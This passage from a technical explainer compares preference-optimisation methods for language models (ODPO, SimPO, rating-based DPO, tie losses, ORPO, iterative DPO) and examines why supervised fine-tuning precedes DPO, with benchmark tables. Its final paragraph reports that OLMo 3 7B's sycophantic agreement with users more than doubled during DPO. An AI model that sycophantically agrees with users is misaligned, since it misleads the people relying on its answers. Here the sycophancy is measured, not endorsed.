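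In both tests, the classifier that set the offsets also scored the results. ODPO therefore had information about the scoring, which DPO did not, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this information from the effect of a margin. Larger values of α also tended to raise both the reward and the KL divergence, so some of the benefit came from moving further from the reference model.

The gain was smaller on Reddit summaries, where the offsets came from human ratings on a seven-point scale and GPT-4 judged the outputs. ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons against DPO at five sampling temperatures, an average of 53.6%. Each of the five figures comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

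### SimPO's target margin

SimPO uses a constant target margin and changes the reward as well:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Dividing by the response length |y| makes the reward proportional to the average log-probability per token, which is close to what guides text generation. Suppose the chosen response averages −0.5 per token and the rejected one −0.75. With β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the settings for the Mistral base model, the expression inside σ is 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1. The gradient weight is 0.75 even though the policy already ranks the pair correctly. It falls to 0.5 when the chosen response's average is 0.8 higher than the rejected one's.

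The SimPO team trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two set-ups. In the "base" set-up, they ran SFT themselves and used the stored UltraFeedback responses. In the "instruct" set-up, they started from a public chat model and used responses it had generated. SimPO beat DPO in all four cases on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. For Llama, the win rate rose from 18.2% to 22.0% in the base set-up and from 40.3% to 44.7% in the instruct set-up. The table shows the Mistral results after the team removed parts of SimPO or added them to DPO.

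| Loss | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2% | 10.3% | 23.0% | 14.7% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% | 15.2% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |
| SimPO without the target margin | 16.8% | 11.7% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% | 9.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% |

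Length normalisation matters more to SimPO than the target margin. Removing length normalisation lowered its AlpacaEval 2 scores in two settings by 9.6 and 13.0 points, while removing the target margin lowered them by 4.7 and 1.2. The 1.2-point drop is about the size of the benchmark's sampling error, and the margin removed there was only 0.3.

How much the target margin helps also depends on the rest of the loss. In the base set-up, it raised SimPO's score by 4.7 points but made no difference to DPO's. In the instruct set-up, it lowered DPO's score. *SimPO* attributes this to the margin that DPO already gets from the reference model. Adding length normalisation to DPO nearly closed the gap with SimPO in the base set-up, where the preference data had a strong length bias, but made DPO worse in the instruct set-up, where chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths.

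Tuning may also have contributed to SimPO's lead. The search ranges allow 48 combinations of learning rate, β and γ for SimPO, compared with 12 combinations of learning rate and β for DPO. The learning rate alone had a large effect. In later SimPO runs on Llama 3 8B Instruct, raising it from 0.0000004 to 0.000001 increased the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 38.8% to 53.7% but lowered accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 77.9% to 57.4%.

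Better preference data narrowed some of the differences. After the team labelled the Llama responses with a stronger reward model, DPO and SimPO had the same raw win rate, 47.5%. SimPO still led by 53.7% to 48.2% after correction for length, because its answers were about 11% shorter. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO led DPO by 72.4% to 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but only by 59.1% to 58.9% on Arena-Hard. The Gemma model trained with SimPO rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. This is evidence that SimPO improved the model, but that comparison didn't include the DPO version.

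More recent work doesn't show that length normalisation is a safe default. The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes separate tuning sweeps for DPO and its length-normalised variant. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), adding length normalisation to a method that weights tokens individually significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Normalisation also reduces the effective β, so adding or removing it without retuning β changes two things at once. To reduce tuning, *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces SimPO's β and γ with a rule based on the reward gaps before training.

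### Learning from ratings

Viano, Zhou and colleagues add rating gaps to the preference data in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026). One of their methods, RDPO, has the same form as ODPO, with an offset proportional to the raw rating gap. They derive it by adding the ratings to the reward in the RLHF objective. Another, ML-RDPO, keeps the DPO loss and adds a squared error:

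L = −log σ(m) + ( Δ − m )² / (2V)

Δ is the rating gap, and V is the assumed variance of its noise. Unlike subtracting a margin, this gives every rated pair a finite best margin, even if its label is never contradicted. For a rating gap of 1, the best margin is 1.23 if V is 1, and 1.003 if V is 0.01, the value in the main experiments. At that value, the label adds very little to the rating gap.

Ratings help most when one response is strongly preferred. Distinguishing a 99.9% preference from a 99.99% one takes thousands of chosen/rejected labels, but ratings can show the difference directly. As a result, the error bound for DPO grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, while the bound for ML-RDPO grows only polynomially if the rating noise is small.

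Viano and colleagues tested the methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two chat benchmarks. RDPO was best in three of the six tests and second or third in the others. They tuned the rating settings on one of the models, choosing from five values, but left DPO's β at 0.1, so DPO may have been at a disadvantage.

Swapping the ratings of the chosen and rejected responses in up to 30% of pairs made RDPO deteriorate quickly when its settings gave the ratings a lot of weight, but hardly affected it when the ratings had less weight. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half the pairs had no ratings.

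People find it hard to give consistent ratings. *ResponseRank* (2025) lists alternatives such as sliders, quality tiers and questions about which of two comparisons is easier. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses judgements of which of two preferences is stronger. Its method, DPO-PoP, takes the policy's current margin on the weaker pair as the target margin for the stronger pair. A cap on the target and a slowly updated copy of the policy keep training stable.

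They trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and derived these comparisons from the dataset's ratings. The "random" version compares randomly selected pairs, so strong preferences appear more often as training targets. The "balanced" version (the paper calls it "iterative") uses every pair equally often. The table gives reward accuracy on test pairs, the win rate against plain DPO according to the reward model UltraRM, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

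| Method | Reward accuracy | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | baseline | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Rating gap as margin | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Rating gap as weight on the loss | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| DPO-PoP, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

A fixed margin helped little, while margins that varied with preference strength helped more. These results are averages over six random seeds, which makes them more reliable than most in this area. However, UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback, so its scores probably favour methods that use the dataset's ratings. On AlpacaEval 2, only the random version of DPO-PoP clearly outperformed DPO.

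Subtracting the rating gap in the loss worked better than multiplying the loss by it, although Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work on separate reward models that found the opposite.

### Changing β instead of the margin

Other methods encode preference strength in β. *SP^2DPO* (2026) assigns each pair a β between 0.03 for a weak or uncertain preference and 0.3 for a strong one. At the start of training, the strong pair has ten times the gradient weight of the weak pair. But a given shift in log-odds also increases its margin ten times as much, so its weight shrinks sooner. After the log-odds of both pairs have shifted by about 10.4, the weak pair has the larger weight. A higher β therefore speeds up learning from strong preferences early on but limits how far they eventually move the policy. Qiu and colleagues used a larger β for the opposite purpose, to restrain easy pairs in multimodal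 models.

Researchers also disagree on which pairs should count for more. ODPO gives more weight to pairs with a large quality gap, while *Margin Adaptive DPO* strengthens the signal from hard pairs and weakens it for easy ones. The first approach can make sense because weak preferences are more likely to have wrong labels, and the second because the policy may already have learned what it can from easy pairs.

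Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, avoid rating individual pairs. They treat β as a random quantity, learn its distribution during training and average the predicted preference over it:

L = −log E_β[ σ( βh ) ]

where h is the reward margin divided by β. The distribution is the same for every pair, so the method doesn't identify strong preferences directly. It mainly changes the shape of the loss. With one of the two distributions they tried, a pair that the policy ranks very wrongly has less influence than it would in DPO. Imai and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points for Pythia 2.8B. They kept DPO at β = 0.1, however, while trying several learning rates for the distribution.

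### Tied responses

Preference strength can also be zero. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. DPO still requires one response in each of these pairs to be labelled as chosen. Many developers drop such pairs. Meta did so for Llama 3, keeping only pairs in which the chosen response was "better" or "significantly better".

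In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of adding tied pairs to DPO's training data. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO kept the policy closer to the reference model, but made translations worse at nearly every level of KL divergence from that model. The same pattern appeared in summarisation.

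Their alternative uses a model of comparisons by Rao and Kupper from 1967, in which a judge declares a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold a. The loss for a clear preference is −log σ(m − a), which is DPO with a constant margin. For a tie, apart from a constant, it is

L = −log σ( m − a ) − log σ( −m − a )

This loss is lowest at m = 0. The team set a = ln 3, so two equally good responses tie half the time. If a tied pair has a reward margin of 2, DPO would keep widening it with a weight of 0.12, while the tie loss narrows it with a weight of 0.67. With this loss, adding tied pairs no longer harmed translations or summaries. The target margin then represents the smallest difference that a judge would notice.

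In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) arrange several responses to a prompt in a graph, with equally good ones in the same layer. They compare only responses from different layers, so ties add nothing to the loss.

### Better classification and better answers

A larger target margin usually helps a model classify preference pairs but doesn't always improve its answers. As the SimPO team raised this margin, γ, reward accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, while the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. Larger values also made the chosen responses less likely. SimPO's reward is the average log-probability, so its reward accuracy also measures how often the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, corrected for length.

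DPO-PoP shows the same conflict in two versions of one method. The balanced version classified 80.0% of test pairs correctly and the random version only 71.1%, yet the random version wrote better answers. The balanced version's advantage in accuracy came from weak preferences, and it did worse on strong ones. Classifying a near-tie correctly raises reward accuracy as much as classifying a clear case correctly, but it improves the answers less.

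In a smaller experiment with 5,000 pairs, using the rating gap as a margin lowered reward accuracy from 62.8% to 61.3% but raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 7.7% to 10.4%. A method that improves only reward accuracy may therefore not give users better answers. *AMaPO* (2025), which also adapts the margin to each pair, uses ranking accuracy as its primary metric, so its accuracy results can't establish that the model writes better answers.

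## The need for supervised fine-tuning first

Developers normally run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO because the DPO loss depends on how two responses' probabilities change relative to each other, not on how likely either one is. Suppose a base model, which has learned only to predict text, gives both responses in a pair a log-probability of −200. If DPO raises the chosen response to −190 and leaves the rejected one at −200, the reward margin at β = 0.1 is 1.0 and the loss is 0.313, as in the worked example. But the chosen response's probability is still about 3 × 10^−83, so the model will never produce it.

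Any particular long response is improbable, even from a good model, so the average probability per token is a better guide. If the chosen response has 100 tokens, DPO has raised the geometric average from 13.5% to 15%. A model that writes such answers fluently might average 61%, which corresponds to a total log-probability of −50. DPO is unlikely to close that gap, because its gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows. If the rejected response stayed at −200, the weight would be 0.0000003 by the time the chosen one reached −50. The SFT loss, −log π(y_w|x), falls only when the chosen response itself becomes more likely, so minimising it keeps raising that response's probability however large the margin is.

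### What preference pairs don't teach

Features that both responses share mostly cancel out of the DPO loss, as they did in the pairs of refusals. Both responses usually address the request, keep to the chat format and stop when they are finished, so DPO does little to teach these behaviours. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, or write the user's next message as well as its own. Preference datasets seldom include such text, so few labels mark it as worse. SFT teaches the chat format more directly because every example demonstrates it.

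SFT also supplies the reference model, which limits what DPO can correct. With β = 0.1, an 80% preference for one response over another shifts the log-odds between them by only 13.9. If the reference model favours a rambling continuation over a proper answer by 100 in log-odds, a user won't notice the shift. Ordinary RLHF has a similar problem, because the policy must generate a good response before the reward model can give it a high score.

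In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues recommend, the SFT model writes both responses in every pair and then serves as the reference model. Many public datasets contain responses from a model that outsiders can't use. In that case, they first fit a reference model to the chosen responses:

π_ref = arg max E[ log π(y_w|x) ]

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the unknown model that wrote the data. In the dialogue experiment in "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", DPO started from a model fine-tuned this way, so the experiment didn't measure how much this step helped.

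SFT on the chosen responses can also make the rejected ones more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) found this in *ORPO* when they fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the chosen responses in the same dataset. Some rejected responses even ended up more likely than the chosen ones. SFT teaches the model to write helpful dialogue in general, and both kinds of response are examples of that, so the preference stage has to separate them.

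### Zephyr with and without SFT

While building Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch per stage. The first SFT stage used UltraChat dialogues, and DPO used UltraFeedback pairs.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
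| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Tunstall and colleagues found that DPO alone did far worse than SFT alone. They conclude that models can't learn from feedback at all without SFT, but their comparison can't establish this because it includes no score for the untrained base model. In one example they print, the DPO-only model solves a riddle about a race in the same words as the full model, then fills the rest of its answer with empty chat-format markers. At least some of its low score therefore reflects a failure to learn the format rather than a lack of knowledge.

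The training settings may have made this failure worse. DPO's peak learning rate was one fortieth of the rate for SFT, so the model probably changed much less overall during DPO than during SFT, even though DPO took more steps (about 2,000, compared with 400 or fewer for SFT) because its batches were smaller.

SFT accounts for nearly all of the final AlpacaEval score. One epoch of DPO added 0.4 points, well within the margin of error, but raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36. Further SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses lowered both scores, so the MT-Bench gain can't have come simply from exposure to better answers.

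More SFT isn't always better, since longer DPO training harmed the Zephyr models trained with more than one epoch of SFT. Tunstall and colleagues don't explain why. Repeated SFT may have made the model's responses less varied, leaving DPO with fewer alternatives to reinforce, but the experiments don't test this.

### Other losses and other starting points

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with four preference losses. They trained on UltraFeedback, starting from either the Mistral 7B base model or a version that had been through SFT on UltraChat. Without SFT, DPO and IPO scored below plain SFT on MT-Bench, while CPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) scored about as well as models that had been through SFT.

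CPO's result probably comes from the SFT term in its loss, but KTO's is harder to explain. KTO labels responses individually as desirable or undesirable, and compares each one's implicit reward with an estimate of the policy's KL divergence instead of with another response's reward. Making a good response more likely lowers its loss, but if a bad response starts with the same implicit reward and gains equally, its loss rises by the same amount and the total doesn't change, as in DPO and IPO.

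Skipping SFT helped on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The four methods scored between 62.3% and 63.1% from the base model, but only 59.1% to 59.9% from the SFT model. SFT alone scored 60.9%. In these runs, SFT seems to have slightly reduced the model's knowledge. A DPO-only model mainly lacks command of the chat format, but multiple-choice questions require too little of this for MMLU to measure the weakness.

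Developers don't have to run SFT themselves, because they can apply DPO to a public model already trained to follow instructions. Saeidi and colleagues also tested this with Mistral 7B Instruct, which scored 7.51 on MT-Bench after DPO and 7.47 after further SFT. Their description of their results isn't always reliable. They write that KTO scored best in this comparison, but their table shows IPO ahead, by 7.60 to 7.51.

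### An explanation from the gradient

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, try to derive the dependence on SFT from the loss itself. Write x_w for the chosen response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and x_l for the same ratio for the rejected response. The DPO loss becomes

L = −log( x_w^β / ( x_w^β + x_l^β ) )

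and its gradients with respect to the two ratios satisfy

|∂L/∂x_w| / |∂L/∂x_l| = x_l / x_w

If the chosen response has doubled in probability and the rejected one has halved, the right-hand side is 0.25, so the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected response's ratio as to the chosen one's. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model trained with DPO learns to avoid bad responses faster than it learns to write good ones.

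They then plot the gradient for every combination of the two probabilities. Its size and direction vary widely, so they argue that the outcome of DPO depends on the model's starting point after SFT. In their account, a poorly fine-tuned model may start with both probabilities low, where the gradient does little to raise the probability of the chosen response.

The first argument is similar to Yan and colleagues' argument about declining likelihoods, and both fail because the imbalance disappears if one uses log-probabilities.

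The problem with the second argument is that Feng and colleagues set both reference probabilities to 1 for their gradient plot, which in effect removes the reference model. In ordinary DPO, the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both ratios start at 1 for every pair, whether SFT went well or badly. The initial gradient with respect to each log-probability is then β/2 in size. This is the same for a weak SFT model as for a strong one, but the weak model has to improve much more. Feng and colleagues are therefore right that DPO depends on SFT, but their plot isn't needed to explain it, and they ran no experiments.

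### Merging the two stages

ORPO starts from the base model and does both jobs at once. Hong and colleagues add a preference term to the SFT loss on the chosen response:

L = L_SFT − λ log σ( log( odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x) ) )

where odds(y|x) = P/(1 − P), and log P is the response's average log-probability per token.

In the earlier length example, the chosen response has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the rejected one −0.75. This gives P values of 0.61 and 0.47, and odds of 1.54 and 0.90. The preference term is 0.46 before weighting. With λ = 0.1, the setting for Mistral, the term adds 0.046 to an SFT loss of 0.5. ORPO is thus mostly SFT, with a mild penalty for making the rejected response too likely.

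Mistral 7B trained with ORPO on only a cleaned version of UltraFeedback scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.32 on MT-Bench. Zephyr, which had a separate SFT stage on other data, scored 11.0% and 7.34. The AlpacaEval difference is about the size of the standard error, so the two did about equally well. In tests on two other models, ORPO's answers to the same prompt were less varied than DPO's.

Hong and colleagues report larger advantages for ORPO over their own DPO runs, but those runs look weak. Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) scored 6.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO and 0.8% with SFT followed by DPO. After SFT and DPO, Llama 2 7B produced text that they couldn't evaluate, although other teams have trained the same model with DPO successfully. The comparison on smaller OPT models is more informative. With a reward model as judge, ORPO won 42% of dialogue comparisons against SFT plus DPO at 125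 million parameters, 49% at 350 million and 71% at 1.3 billion.

ORPO's results show that SFT and preference training can be combined in one stage, but not that SFT is unnecessary or that one stage is better than two.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* later tested the second point directly by splitting ORPO into an SFT stage and a preference stage without the SFT term. Llama 3.1 8B was the base model, and both stages used UltraFeedback, so the SFT stage added no new data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

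| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Base | ORPO in one stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT | ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

The separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage helped only when the preference stage dropped the SFT term. ORPO then did about as well as DPO. A similar one-stage method, aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), gained less from the same change, with its AlpacaEval 2 score rising from 14.5% to 16.4%. The team ran the one-stage versions for up to two epochs to keep the amount of training similar, and tuned the learning rate for each set-up.

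Continuing to imitate the chosen responses during preference training seems to hold a chat model back but help with maths. On GSM8K, *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO with an SFT term did much better than plain DPO, even when plain DPO started from an SFT model. The difference between chat and maths is probably because likelihood displacement does more harm in maths.

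### How much SFT is enough

The same study of ORPO and DPO also measured how much SFT data the preference stage needs. The team used SFT to train seven versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different amounts of UltraChat, from 1% (about 2,000 dialogues) to 100% (about 208,000). They then applied eight preference methods to each version and to the base model.

With 5% to 10% of the dialogues (roughly 10,000 to 20,000), most methods reached at least 95% of their win rate with the full dataset. The better methods had a win rate of about 28% on this model, so a 5% shortfall is only about 1.4 points. DPO and IPO did best when SFT data was scarcest, at 1% to 5%. Both have a reference model, though the team doesn't establish that this is the reason.

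This result fits the view that SFT mainly teaches the format of a conversation, which a model can learn from far fewer examples than it would need to acquire new knowledge. But the experiment covers only one model and one general chat benchmark, and each method kept the settings that had worked best with the full SFT dataset. A specialised task may need more examples, or different ones. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, for instance, an extra round of SFT on safe responses helped a model that had already been fine-tuned on unrelated instructions.

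### Starting from a base model

Since 2025, several teams have run DPO directly on base models, with good results in maths. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, first checked whether their models needed SFT. The table gives average scores on four maths benchmarks. The step-by-step prompt tells the model to reason in steps and put its final answer in a box. The SFT examples are worked solutions rewritten by DeepSeek-V3.

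| Set-up | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain question | 16.9% | 14.0% |
| Base model, step-by-step prompt | 56.7% | 1.9% |
| SFT, plain question | 50.7% | 25.2% |
| SFT, step-by-step prompt | 45.7% | 25.5% |

A one-sentence prompt worked better than SFT for Qwen, but it reduced Llama's score to almost zero, and Llama needed SFT to follow the required format. Tu and colleagues therefore ran DPO on the Qwen base model but on a fine-tuned Llama. The most likely reason for the difference is that Qwen's pretraining data already contained many questions with worked answers, so its "base" model had in effect been through some SFT.

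For each problem in a training set, the model wrote eight responses. In the simplest version, a random correct response became the chosen one and a random wrong response the rejected one. A single round of DPO on these pairs raised Qwen's average from 56.7% to 63.0%, and selecting the pairs more carefully with a reward model raised it to 64.0%. Qwen with SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers scored 62.5%. SFT made DPO possible for Llama, but DPO raised its average only from 25.4% to 26.5%.

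Drawing the pairs from the model's own responses removes part of the need for SFT, because every chosen response is then one the model can already write. But the model still has to be right some of the time. Llama scored 1.9% with the prompt. If it solved every problem with that probability, eight attempts would include both a correct and a wrong answer for only about 14% of problems. At Qwen's score of 56.7%, the figure would be about 99%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so the true figure for Qwen would be lower, but the contrast explains why Qwen can start without SFT and Llama can't.

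Repeating the process helped further, and after three rounds, in which the team also updated the reward model, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.8%. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 problems, checking only the final answers. It averaged 48.2% on five harder benchmarks. Two models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning averaged 48.8% and 47.7%. These differences are negligible, because solving one more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 would add 0.7 points if that benchmark counts for a fifth of the average. DPO needed a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the stronger of the two reinforcement learning runs took a day and a half on 32 GPUs.

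Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had trained the same base model with iterative DPO a month earlier, also using rule-based checks of the answers. Their model page, *Online-DPO-R1*, describes the results as comparable to PPO's. The model averaged 47.0% in Tu and colleagues' comparison. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (2025) uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B both as a base model and after SFT on 15,000 examples, treating SFT as optional.

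Unlike Zephyr's failed run, the successful runs used the model's own responses instead of stored ones, a base model that could already follow a simple prompt, and problems with checkable answers. They don't show that DPO on stored chat data would work without SFT, and nearly all used Qwen models.

### Between SFT and reinforcement learning

Published recipes for general-purpose open models, such as Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, still place DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, runs each of these stages on OLMo 3 7B with the following settings.

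| Stage | Starting model | Learning rate | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Base | 0.00008 | two epochs |
| DPO | SFT | 0.000001 | one epoch |
| GRPO | DPO | 0.000001 | 450 steps |

The learning rate for SFT is 80 times the rate for DPO, so each SFT step can change the model far more. With DPO's β of 5, an 80% preference would shift the log-odds by only 0.28 in the standard loss, so the loss used here probably divides log-probabilities by length, which requires a larger β.

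*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that when a model had already been through SFT, more SFT on the chosen responses lowered its scores on every task, but DPO on the same data raised its performance. In 125,000 of the pairs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected response. Because imitating the chosen responses did harm, they were probably no better than what the SFT model could already write. If so, the improvement must have come from the contrast with worse responses. This supports the delta learning hypothesis more strongly than Pan and colleagues' experiments could, since many of the chosen responses in those experiments came from more capable models.

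DPO also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. The OLMo team ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, one trained with SFT and DPO and the other with SFT only. They filtered the training problems separately for each version. The version with DPO consistently performed better. On AIME 2025, where reinforcement learning could add little to the DPO model, the SFT-only version nearly caught up. DPO may therefore matter less for skills that reinforcement learning trains directly.

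Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily undo the side effects of DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often OLMo 3 7B sycophantically agreed with users after each training stage. The rate more than doubled during DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. DPO on only the preference pairs from the large and small Qwen models led to more sycophantic agreement than DPO on pairs that a GPT model had judged.
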